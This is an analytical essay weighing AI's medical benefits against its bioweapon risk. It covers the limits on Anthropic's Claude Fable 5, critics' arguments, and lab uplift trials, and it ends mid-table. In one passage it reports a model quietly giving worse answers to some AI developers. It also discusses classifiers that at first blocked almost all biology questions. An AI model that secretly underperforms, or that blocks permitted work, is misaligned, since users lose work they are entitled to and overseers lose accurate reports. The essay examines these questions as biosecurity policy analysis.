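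Two later texts argue more directly that the danger is overstated. *Bio defenseless*, an Air Street Press essay from about the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was new, gives an investor's view. Its publisher, Air Street Capital, works with companies that use AI to design drugs. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post for Cremieux by an anonymous biologist, calls the potential of AI in biology "tremendous" and Anthropic's warnings fearmongering.

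### The reasons they give

Their best reason is that attackers lack the advanced laboratory skills, equipment, premises and materials that drug companies have. Air Street Press finds it hard to imagine an attacker who has all of these but needs AI because they can't find instructions in papers and textbooks. History gives the argument some support. In *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, the software engineer Christina Sørensen (2026) recounts that Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, but attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995 and failed every time. Islamic State spent more than ten million dollars a year on chemical and biological weapons and carried out dozens of chemical attacks, but never had a biological weapon it could use.

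This is a real reason to treat medicine and weapons differently. The same AI can do a lot for a company with a working laboratory and very little for a group without one, as in the earlier table. That justifies worrying less about amateurs, but not about governments. Air Street Press acknowledges that states with elite scientists and proper facilities would have far less trouble turning biological design tools into weapons.

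The investors add that there are easier ways to cause large-scale harm, such as building a bomb. This is another difference between the two cases, because a patient with Alzheimer's has no easier alternative to a new drug. The argument is weaker for the rare attacker who specifically wants an epidemic.

A second argument is that existing tools are dual use too. Andreessen mentions fire and rocks, and Cremieux's guest says that all technology is dual use. This applies equally to medicine and weapons, so it gives no reason to expect more from AI in one than in the other. The biologist makes a more useful point, that companies build products to satisfy customers, and such products have seldom turned out to be so dangerous that governments needed to restrict them in advance. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were built to kill. The record of past consumer products is a fair starting point for judging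 an unfamiliar one, but evidence about the particular product should then count for more.

The biologist is closer to Amodei on the underlying abilities than the post's tone suggests. The biologist grants that a model that suddenly became able to cure a disease might well be able to devise new weapons, but expects progress to be gradual, so that governments can respond as problems appear. However, gradual progress gives a warning only if somebody is measuring it, and the biologist doesn't trust the existing measurements.

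The biologist also argues that no amount of intelligence can replace slow experiments on living things. A perfect drug for a given disease may exist among the roughly 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, but nobody can find it by reasoning alone. This is an odd argument for an optimist to rely on, because taken alone it lowers the hopes for medicine more than the fear of weapons. The need for experiments delays cures, and the biologist accordingly writes of new therapies "over the course of the next several decades". It would also delay a new kind of weapon, but it would not reduce the danger that worries Amodei most in the near term, which is that AI could help somebody repeat what experts already know how to do.

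Cremieux's guest puts the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, who must show that a technology's harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. A commentary in Fortune (2024) similarly predicted that policies such as "attempting to regulate math" would fail for AI without a "material change in marginal risk", and 1a3orn's two tests set much the same standard. Air Street Press is the most specific about what would change its mind. Research would have to show that attackers can get round the need for a laboratory, that models can help them solve problems as they work, and that this would make them more inclined to choose biological weapons.

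This is defensible as a rule about when to regulate, since restrictions have drawbacks and governments have overreacted before. The biologist's best example is cryptography, which the United States once controlled as a munition. The American deregulation of airlines in 1978 is a much weaker example. That law lifted controls on fares and routes but left the safety rules in place, and safety rules are what Amodei wants to copy.

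The rule becomes a problem when people use it to decide what to believe. A lack of proof that AI helps attackers does not show that it doesn't, particularly when the most direct experiments would be illegal. If the optimists mean to make a forecast, they are also applying an unequal standard, because they don't ask for the same proof of benefits. Air Street Press treats gene-editing enzymes that worked in human cells as a sign of life-changing medicine to come, long before any patient has benefited. By the standard it sets for weapons, it would have to wait for evidence that AI can get a drug past every later obstacle.

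### The limits on Claude Fable 5

The remaining complaint, that restrictions fall on legitimate researchers, was hypothetical until June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic presented the model as a leading tool for drug discovery, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. But it had set automated filters, called classifiers, to send almost every biology question to an older, weaker model.

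Users could at least see when the biology limits had redirected them. Fortune (2026) reported that the first wave of anger was about a different limit, under which Fable 5 would quietly give worse answers to some people doing advanced AI development.

They still objected to the limits. Cremieux's guest complained that people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and feared that governments might require such limits on every new model. Sørensen, who takes the risk from trained scientists seriously, wrote that the limits frustrated legitimate researchers and hobbyists, and that a program that laboratories use for routine design work could no longer use the best models.

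Another critic was an AI professor whom Amodei once mentored and who has a high inherited risk of cancer. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, the professor noted that Fable 5 was far less useful for cancer research than its less powerful predecessors. But the professor is not a technology optimist and wants AI development to slow down, so thinking the filter was clumsy doesn't require thinking the danger is small.

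In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had deliberately blocked almost everything because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody else. It said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift". It also said that a precise filter is hard to build because good and bad projects can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

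Anthropic relaxed the filter in the same announcement. In its testing, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday health questions, help students and support doctors with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits, which left the model unusable for professional biology.

That is still roughly the position. In its current rules, set out in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic advises against using the newer Fable 5.2 for biological research or drug development. Scientists can instead apply for vetted access to a related model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By the end of the summer, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in an access programme set up with the US government.

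The critics were right about the original filter. The 85% cut in blocking, with the dangerous topics still blocked, suggests that much of what it caught was harmless. But the change mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Professional research is still blocked, and there the useful and dangerous questions overlap most, so a better filter may not be able to separate them. Sørensen doubts that any filter can do so by judging one question at a time, because you can't tell a scientist's purpose from an ordinary technical question.

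Losing Fable 5 matters to a cancer laboratory only if the model is better than what the laboratory had before, and Anthropic says that same improvement makes it dangerous. Someone who thinks the loss is serious, but that attackers would gain nothing, needs to explain why the model would help researchers and not attackers. Pointing out that caution harms research doesn't explain that difference.

The biologist replies that nobody outside Anthropic can check its claim, because the company doesn't publish the contents of its tests for biological danger. So the biologist inspected BioMysteryBench, a biology test that Anthropic had released, and within an hour found several apparent errors, including a question about a "human organ" whose data came from a mouse. This is a good reason to trust the secret tests less, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small, since a carelessly made test can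 miss a real danger as easily as it can indicate a false one.

### The trained person with bad intent

The hardest case for the optimists is a malicious expert. They can say that a beginner lacks a laboratory and practical skill, but a trained virologist may have both. Anthropic says that researchers using its Mythos 5 model sped up parts of drug discovery about tenfold, as HLTH (2026) reported. If AI can do that for an ordinary scientist, the optimists need to explain why it couldn't do the same for a malicious one.

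The optimists' best reply is that AI would help scientists who want to make biological weapons, but that hardly any do. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Many of these scientists could do a great deal of harm without AI but don't want to, and becoming more productive wouldn't make them more likely to want an epidemic. In medicine, huge numbers of researchers already want to cure diseases and lack only the ability. AI could therefore help would-be attackers and medical researchers equally and still do far more good than harm.

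A Danish government assessment that Sørensen discusses estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in virology that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one in a million of them attempts an attack in a given year, and that AI raises the chance of making the virus from 20% to 40%, which was Righetti's guess for biologists with a laboratory doctorate. Expected successes would then rise from 0.006 a year to 0.012, or from about one every 170 years to one every 80. If one success in ten led to an epidemic that killed a million people, AI would add 600 expected deaths a year. An optimist who expects AI to save millions of lives could accept these estimates and still want scientists to have the model.

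The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which is invented. At one in ten thousand, the same calculation gives 60,000 deaths a year, and nobody has good evidence for either figure. An expert interviewed by Transformer said there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. That is too few to show what has been stopping people, and some skilled people may have wanted to attack but given up because the work was too hard. At least one skilled person did have the wish, since Bruce Ivins was a professional. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* suggests that the company thinks it has encountered other candidates, though the word "possible" makes this uncertain.

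Sørensen also replies that even a trained person is only one member of a team. The American weapons programme that ended in 1969 employed microbiologists, engineers, vets, statisticians and even ornithologists. A drug company can hire such people openly, whereas an attacker has to recruit them in secret, which police and intelligence services are good at noticing. So a tool that makes a scientist with colleagues, suppliers and a budget ten times more productive may help the same scientist much less when working alone and in secret. This is a better answer than saying that AI is useless to attackers, because it explains why the same tool would help a drug company more than an attacker.

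But this protection may not last. Optimists hope that AI will give every scientist the equivalent of a team, and companies are already selling products on that basis. In July, HLTH (2026) described an Anthropic platform, designed to work like a research team, in which one AI agent coordinates more than 60 scientific tools and databases. The platform does analysis, not bench work, and according to the Danish assessment, current models are nowhere near replacing a whole team. As models get closer to doing so, medicine will benefit more, but optimists will be less able to count on an attacker's isolation as a protection.

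Neither reply works for a state weapons programme, which already has the team, the laboratory and the motive. Sørensen thinks such a programme is held back by having more possible designs than people can test, and that AI helps most with searching through them. Cremieux's guest, an optimist, says that because of Chinese models, American restrictions would delay access to the most advanced abilities by less than a year. If so, blocking questions to Claude won't stop a determined government for long. That is a reason to think the restrictions are weak, but it doesn't reduce the danger from states.

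## The view that AI will not soon cure disease

People who doubt that AI will soon cure disease disagree about its biological weapons risk. Some still fear AI-assisted attacks, while others think biology is too slow and too physical for AI to change much in either medicine or weapons. Both groups give similar reasons for doubting the cures.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician, gave the fullest version of those reasons in her March 2026 essay, *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*. The essay disputes the AI companies' promise that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, will cure cancer. Javorsky directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he was diagnosed, about 20% of patients survived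 for five years. When she looked again 14 years later, the figure was 21.9%.

### Limits that more intelligence might not remove

Javorsky first asks of any hard problem whether a lack of intelligence is holding it up. For cancer, she mostly thinks it isn't, because the world already has more good scientists than laboratory places for them, and new treatments haven't kept pace with the growth of medical knowledge. She says this knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020. The Center for Humane Technology, which interviewed her in April, later said in a correction that the paper behind the figure gives no method for it.

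Even a reliable figure wouldn't prove much. AI companies are promising the ability to work out what papers show when taken together, which is different from publishing more of them. If Amodei is right that a few people make most of the major discoveries, that suggests progress is limited by a kind of talent that a count of scientists doesn't measure.

She is more convincing about the specific obstacles. AlphaFold worked because biologists had spent decades putting measured protein structures into one public database. Nothing similar exists for cancer, and the United States doesn't even have a shared national store of the genetic data and scans that its hospitals already collect. An article in Transformer made the same argument soon after Amodei's August post about cancer, and added that some of the missing data are very hard to get. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers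 can't take a full set of measurements from a tumour cell and then watch how it changes.

Javorsky also argues that biology has no basic rules from which an AI could work everything out. According to a summary of the essay, computers covering the whole Earth would take the age of the universe to simulate a week of one person's life. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because AlphaFold didn't simulate proteins from the laws of physics either. It learned from measurements, and an AI might learn to make useful predictions about patients in the same way if somebody collected the data.

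The length of trials is harder to reduce. People who caught Covid usually showed symptoms within 7 to 10 days, so a vaccine trial could produce results quickly. In cancer or Alzheimer's, researchers often have to follow patients for five or six years. The scientist Ruxandra Teslo points out in the Transformer article that a drug with better odds of working still takes just as long to test. Trials could be shortened with a biomarker, an early sign in the body that reliably predicts how a patient will do. AI could help find biomarkers, but it would have to learn from trials that run at today's pace.

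The last obstacle is money. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant to them, so a good new antibiotic sells poorly. Companies have dropped promising ones for that reason, including some that AI discovered. In *F Cancer*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, agrees that a perfect AI wouldn't help with this, but he thinks Javorsky underrates the importance of better algorithms. He quotes the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who said that models trained on human language are not particularly good at chemistry or biology.

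Javorsky's obstacles are nearly the same as the limits Amodei lists. But Amodei expects a much more capable AI to find ways around many of them, for example by inventing better measurements, while Javorsky would rather pay people to work on the measurements now. She compares the $540 billion she expects investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of the National Cancer Institute, which funds most basic cancer research in the United States. The investors would not necessarily have given their money to cancer research otherwise.

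She is also more hopeful than the "can't" in her title suggests, and doubts the promise about superintelligence much more than she doubts AI in general. In the interview she calls herself "super bullish" about AI in medicine and expects a lot of progress against cancer in the next decade. She wants this to come from specialised tools that read mammograms, design drugs or predict which compounds will be toxic, together with better data and reformed trials.

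### The same writers on weapons

The Future of Life Institute also warns about AI and biological weapons. In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the institute, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) said that language models had already lowered the level of biological competence a malicious person needs. Much of their evidence was about information that chatbots would give people, including students in a classroom exercise. That evidence doesn't show that anyone could then do the laboratory work.

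The institute's later work is more careful. In June 2025 it funded and helped to organise a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington, which the Federation of American Scientists describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The report reflects only the views of its authors, but they include Hamza Chaudhry, who co-wrote the 2024 warning. In a background paper for the meeting, he called AI's help to attackers "currently marginal" and wrote that most past attempts by groups outside governments had failed because the work was so complex. He still worried about the future, partly because automated laboratories might remove the need for the hands-on skill that has kept amateurs out.

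Together, the institute's publications suggest that intelligence won't help cancer researchers overcome the difficulties of biology but might help an attacker do so. Javorsky comes closest to explaining this difference at the end of the interview, where she says that specialised tools can deliver the benefits without the "systemic risks" of superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence, likewise wants rapid work on AI tools that help to cure diseases, but no autonomous AI that is smarter than people.

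This may be a good answer to the fear that people will lose control of AI, but it does little about weapons. The risks Javorsky names are unemployment and extinction. The institute's warnings about biology don't depend on superintelligence, and some of them concern the very tools she recommends. Chaudhry and Klein's leading example is a company that predicted the toxicity of possible drugs. When its researchers tested whether somebody could misuse their system, it proposed thousands of potentially toxic chemicals. Toxicity prediction is therefore dual use even though it is specialised, and it is one of the uses of AI in cancer research that Javorsky praises most.

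The distinction she draws in the interview between infectious and chronic diseases reconciles the two beliefs better. She argues that medicine has done well against infectious diseases because the treatment attacks a microbe and leaves the human body alone, but badly against complex chronic diseases, where the body itself has gone wrong. (She says that nobody has cured a complex chronic disease, though the Center for Humane Technology's corrections mention hepatitis C and some leukaemias.) Most of the obstacles she describes concern altering a chronic disease in a living person and then proving that the change helped. Somebody copying a known threat doesn't need to discover anything, run trials or find paying customers. One can therefore consistently believe that a lack of intelligence and knowledge explains little of the delay in curing cancer but much of the rarity of attacks.

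But an attacker who doesn't face Javorsky's obstacles still needs hands-on skill, materials and secrecy. Anyone who fears AI-assisted attacks has to believe that AI can lower at least some of these barriers enough to matter, and evidence about cancer can't settle whether it can. The experts at the meeting sensibly advised against two kinds of overconfidence: assuming that a model's impressive answers will turn into real capability, as the 2024 paper did, and assuming that today's bottlenecks will last.

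A critic could also point out that the institute wants to stop superintelligence, and that its campaign benefits if people believe both that AI won't bring cures and that it will bring weapons. The institute has promoted the first belief heavily. It ran a meme contest about Javorsky's essay with $100 gift cards as prizes, and released a video called *The Embarrassingly Simple Reason AI Can't Cure Cancer*, whose title leaves out the half of her argument about what AI can do. This is a reason to check the institute's claims carefully, but it doesn't establish motivated asymmetry, since the two beliefs are compatible and mostly come from different people on its staff.

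Two articles in Transformer, a publication about AI, offer a cleaner test because one person probably wrote both. The August article on cancer and an earlier one on biological risk each mention the writer's doctoral study in neuroscience. Both treat laboratory work as a manual skill that is hard to automate. In the cancer article, Jacob Kimmel, who runs a biotechnology company, says that robots still struggle with biology research because nobody can reproduce the human hand. In the article on biological risk, the writer says that all the textbooks on earth couldn't teach a theatre student to handle tiny volumes of liquid without contaminating them, and that machines can't yet fully automate complex work such as making proteins.

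The two articles reach different conclusions without applying a double standard. The cancer article says confidently that cures will take a long time. The article on biological risk leaves open how much AI helps attackers, and most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for it worry more about trained people than about beginners. Trained people can do the physical work that AI can't, so the experts' concern fits well with what Kimmel says about robots.

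The two articles assume different levels of AI. The cancer article assumes, for the sake of argument, billions of superintelligences with vast numbers of laboratory robots, and argues that they would still have to wait for patients to get better or die. The article on biological risk is mostly about the AI of early 2026. A proper comparison of the two beliefs has to assume the same AI in both. If robots learned to do skilled laboratory work, a shortage of skilled workers would no longer hold back researchers or attackers, but a five-year trial would still take five years. So the more capable the assumed AI is, the easier it is to defend believing both that cures will come slowly and that the danger is serious.

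### Doubting both

*Omniscience is Not Omnipotence*, a post on the blog eurydicelives, argues that an AI that knew everything would still be far from able to do everything. It says that people who worry about AI picture biology as a factory that turns the right instructions into the product. In reality, the materials are expensive and fragile, and the work often fails. A common laboratory antibody costs over a hundred dollars for about a tenth of a milligram, and would presumably be cheaper if antibodies were easy to make.

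eurydicelives uses the slowness of medicine as evidence about weapons. If working cells and proteins were easy to produce, the blogger asks, are scientists hiding perfect cell therapies for cancer just for fun? Professionals with every advantage find this work hard, so an amateur at home will find it much harder. That is a fair inference about laboratory work, though part of the difficulty of a cure is that it has to be safe for the patient.

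The writer eurydicelives applies the lab bottleneck to both medicine and weapons, but says attackers face an extra obstacle. They have to buy unusual supplies and use equipment for months without anyone asking questions, while a cancer researcher can order the same things openly. The writer accepts that a trained person or a government could do serious damage, but says this was about equally true five years ago.

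The argument then relies on multiplying the chances of success at each step, which gives a very low number. The multiplication is correct, but small improvements multiply too, as in the earlier five-step model. In a generic project with 20 steps that each have a 90% chance of working, raising each chance to 95%, roughly what "slightly easier" might mean, would lift the chance of first-try success from 12% to 36%. Someone who believes a project has many fragile steps therefore can't treat slight help with all of them as negligible. The argument still holds for the parts that AI doesn't affect, mainly materials and the risk of getting caught.

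A reader objected on different grounds in the comments that if AI transforms the whole economy, people with little understanding of biology may routinely carry out experiments that an AI designed, or robots may do it with hardly any supervision. The blogger, eurydicelives, had already argued that nobody could build or take over such a laboratory unnoticed. But in the reader's scenario nobody would need to hide one, because many ordinary companies would have them. These laboratories would also speed up medical research, so the objection, if correct, counts against the blogger's doubts about both medical benefits and weapons risk.

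Scholars of past weapons programmes have a more specific argument, based on tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, notes that since the 1980s experts have expected one technology after another, including gene editing, to let untrained people make biological weapons easily. She thinks they keep confusing access to instructions with the ability to follow them.

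Her main example is a Soviet weapon that an institute in Russia designed and a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory had extensive written instructions, samples and a trained staff, but it needed five years to succeed. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took a further three years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original. She argues that instructions are never universal because the water, the equipment and the people's experience differ from one laboratory to the next.

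Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes tacit knowledge in individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have skills, some of which they don't know they have and can pass on only by working next to somebody for a long time. Teams have communal knowledge that no member holds alone, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have working habits that help or prevent learning. Secret programmes are bad at developing, sharing and retaining tacit knowledge, since they usually start with little expertise and keep their people apart to avoid detection.

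This claim and Sandbrink's expectation that AI would lower the communal barrier could both be right, because the two writers mean different things by "communal". Sandbrink means knowledge spread among specialists, and a model trained on what they all wrote can bring much of it together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means knowledge that a group creates by working together and never writes down, so no model could have been trained on it.

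Her theory ought to apply to medicine too, so a drug company that moves production to a new factory should also find that instructions aren't enough. But the company can openly send the original team, and its staff have the background to spot bad advice from an AI, which she says a beginner would lack. She therefore has a stated reason to expect AI to help legitimate scientists more than a secret programme. She doesn't doubt the medical benefits, and warns that exaggerated fear of weapons could restrict useful medical technology. She is therefore closer to the optimists of the previous section than to eurydicelives, though people who doubt both effects can use her evidence.

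The Soviet case suggests that AI won't help much if it is like the documents that arrived at Stepnogorsk, but might help a lot if it is more like the visiting scientists, who could look at what was going wrong and answer questions. A current language model is somewhere in between. It can answer questions and look at a photograph, but it can't notice that somebody is holding an instrument badly unless that person thinks to show it. Her history also concerns a state programme that eventually succeeded, so it is better evidence that such work is slow than that it is impossible.

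Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base a similar mixture of doubts on the history of technology. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity. Electric power took nearly 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect AI to change the economy over decades, because a new method has to become a usable product, and then people and institutions have to change how they work.

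They think this takes longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use for an early warning. They also say that advancing knowledge will often require experiments on people, such as drug trials, and that societies won't and shouldn't let AI developers scale these up quickly.

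Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks both come mainly from people using AI, so faster progress in the underlying methods doesn't directly produce either. The same rule applies to both, but slow adoption affects them differently. They cite an estimate that in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Such estimates describe typical users, which makes them useful for predicting when the average hospital will improve but much less useful for predicting attacks. The danger of an attack comes from the rare person who adopts a tool early, uses it with great determination, and has no regulator or hospital board to satisfy. The need for tacit knowledge and materials might still stop that person, but slow adoption by everyone else would not.

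Narayanan and Kapoor want society to deal with catastrophic risks through resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which suggests that they think such harm is possible. In a 2026 update with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call resilience the most neglected defence. They also accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep growing fast. They now argue that its effects will be slow because of limits on how quickly people and organisations can change, and because of the growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended tasks where it can't.

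### Where recent progress strains the doubts

Some of the most impressive recent progress in AI does not weaken Javorsky's argument. In the interview, she distinguished mathematics and physics, which have known rules, from biology, which doesn't. She agreed that AI could speed up mathematics and physics enormously, so she would have expected the many AI proofs since then.

Her division between specialised tools and general models is harder to defend. She said in April that scientists were making progress with models built for a single purpose, not with ChatGPT. But Claude, a general model, can already design working proteins and, by Anthropic's account, beat experts at some complex biological tasks. The Eli Lilly chief's remark about language models looks dated for the same reason. If general models become the best tools for drug research, relying on narrow tools and leaving the riskier systems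 unbuilt would mean giving up some of the medical benefits.

AI progress has also weakened the broadest claims about tacit knowledge. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test designed to capture hands-on experience. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, suggested to Transformer that people may call some knowledge "tacit" only because they need years of practice to remember so many scattered facts, while a model doesn't. That would explain how a model with no lab experience did so well. The result doesn't show that the model can pass on physical skill, and it has no bearing on the knowledge that a team creates together.

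The evidence that doubters cite can also be out of date. A participant at the Washington meeting complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Anybody who uses such studies to argue that AI gives attackers no real help is describing models that few people still use. People who cite old failures of AI in medicine face the same problem.

Clinical trials, by contrast, have hardly changed. When Transformer's cancer article appeared, no drug that its developer described as discovered by AI had reached the market, and nobody had found a general way to learn in one year what happens to patients over five. The barriers that have weakened so far are mostly in design and troubleshooting, which matter to both researchers and attackers, while patients must still wait for long trials. If that pattern continues, people who now doubt both effects will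 have more reason to worry about weapons than to expect quick cures. The exception is someone like eurydicelives, whose doubts about weapons depend mostly on materials and the risk of getting caught.

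## Experiments on whether AI helps people do lab biology

Many of the arguments so far depend on whether AI helps people do practical lab work that would otherwise take training. Until 2026 the evidence came mostly from exams, written plans and hands-on studies with ten people or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

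### A trial with 153 beginners

Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biology or a related subject, so the group did not represent the general public. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

Both groups spent four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus, using harmless materials. Staff told them what to produce but not how, or which supplies to pick, and they were not allowed to ask another person for help. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The internet group had search engines, online textbooks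 and YouTube. The judges did not know which group had produced the results.

The researchers had announced in advance that success would mean completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it, and five of the 76 without. Nearly everyone had expected more, both from the AI and from the beginners:

| Success on the core tasks | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
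| Assumed by the researchers when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.15 |
| Predicted by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.25 |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The observed ratio depends on nine people, so it is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI may have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The forecasters' ratio of 2.25 is inside that range. Their clearest mistake was underestimating how hard the work is, since even 2.62 times the internet group's rate would be only about 17%, well below the 27% they predicted. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

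So the trial can't show that AI made no difference, but 73 of the 77 beginners still failed to do this work after eight weeks with the AI of mid-2025.

The secondary results slightly favour AI. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who came to nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant gap. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers split the later work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. The exception was the last step of a task that involved assembling DNA.

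After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. An analysis chosen afterwards deserves less trust than one announced beforehand, but this one fits the step-by-step results. Small gains at many steps can multiply, as in the five-step model earlier, but here the gains mostly helped people get further before failing.

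Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Neither those who used the models most nor those who uploaded the most photographs were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The second result is a little surprising if a model that can look at a failing experiment is supposed to substitute for an experienced colleague.

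People who think tacit knowledge protects us can cite all of this. Video seems to have taught more about handling cells than text did, as Ouagrham-Gormley's account of instructions would suggest. But one result from the same trial counts against that view: more than half of the internet group, who had almost no experience and no teacher, learned to grow cells. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. The result should lower our estimate of how much AI adds and raise our estimate of what a determined beginner can do without it.

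The trial implies very little about drug discovery, because companies don't give that work to undergraduates with two weeks' experience. It is much more relevant to the hope that AI will let a small clinic or a provincial hospital do laboratory work that used to need specialists. The result counts against that hope about as much as it counts against the fear that AI could train bioterrorists. Someone who considers the trial too small and too early to be reassuring about weapons can't consistently use it to dismiss that benefit.

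The trial's conditions were easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain in secret, and it never asked anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial therefore has no bearing on doubts like those of eurydicelives about supplies and the risk of getting caught. But the participants had only eight weeks of half-days, couldn't study at home and had just four hours of training in using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the best AI could do.

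### Why AI didn't help more

The trial's result could mean that hands-on skill was the obstacle and better advice wouldn't have helped, or that the advice was bad. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to tell these explanations apart in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Working with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

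They concentrated on the DNA task. Before doing any practical work, a participant had to choose the right materials and method. Someone can make those choices entirely at a computer, so a language model ought to be good at them. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed. If 56 people knew what to do and 44 of them still failed, the problem seems to have been their practical skill.

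But many of the 56 had asked for the correct materials along with other things. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. That leaves 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count.

If the other 31 people had also had a sound plan and had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done. Of the 29 people with a sound plan, 17 still failed, so hands-on skill was an obstacle, but a smaller one than it appeared from the headline result.

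The conversations show that some of the bad plans came from the models' advice, which was often wrong, and a beginner had no way to recognise the errors. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that people with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly phrased questions. The second improvement may matter more for beginners, who don't know the vocabulary. These findings weaken any argument that relies on the 2025 result to describe today's AI. They don't show greater uplift, though, because the researchers checked what newer models would advise and didn't have new beginners follow the advice in a laboratory. SecureBio also has a long-standing concern about this danger, so it would be good for somebody else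 to repeat the work.

An experienced biologist would probably have caught these errors or chosen the materials without asking. Fixing the errors should therefore help beginners more than experts, whatever the beginners are trying to do. Someone who is excited about what 2026 models can do for biologists, but relies on a trial of 2025 models to say that AI is useless for weapons, is applying an unequal standard, because the two beliefs rest on models from different years.

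### Tests at a computer

In biology tasks done on a computer, the same generation of models helped beginners a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for them. It was published in the same month as the Active Site trial. In the study, 57 beginners worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 were scientists or engineers from other fields who could program, and each worked either with AI or without it throughout.

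With AI, beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points that made them roughly 3.4 times as accurate. The headline that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate somewhat overstated the gain, because 4.16 is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The effect is still large and statistically solid, but even with AI, the average beginner got most of the answers wrong.

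One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which o3 outscored most expert virologists. A more recent score comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is a document about a new model's abilities and risks, which the developer publishes at release.)

| Virology Capabilities Test | Score |
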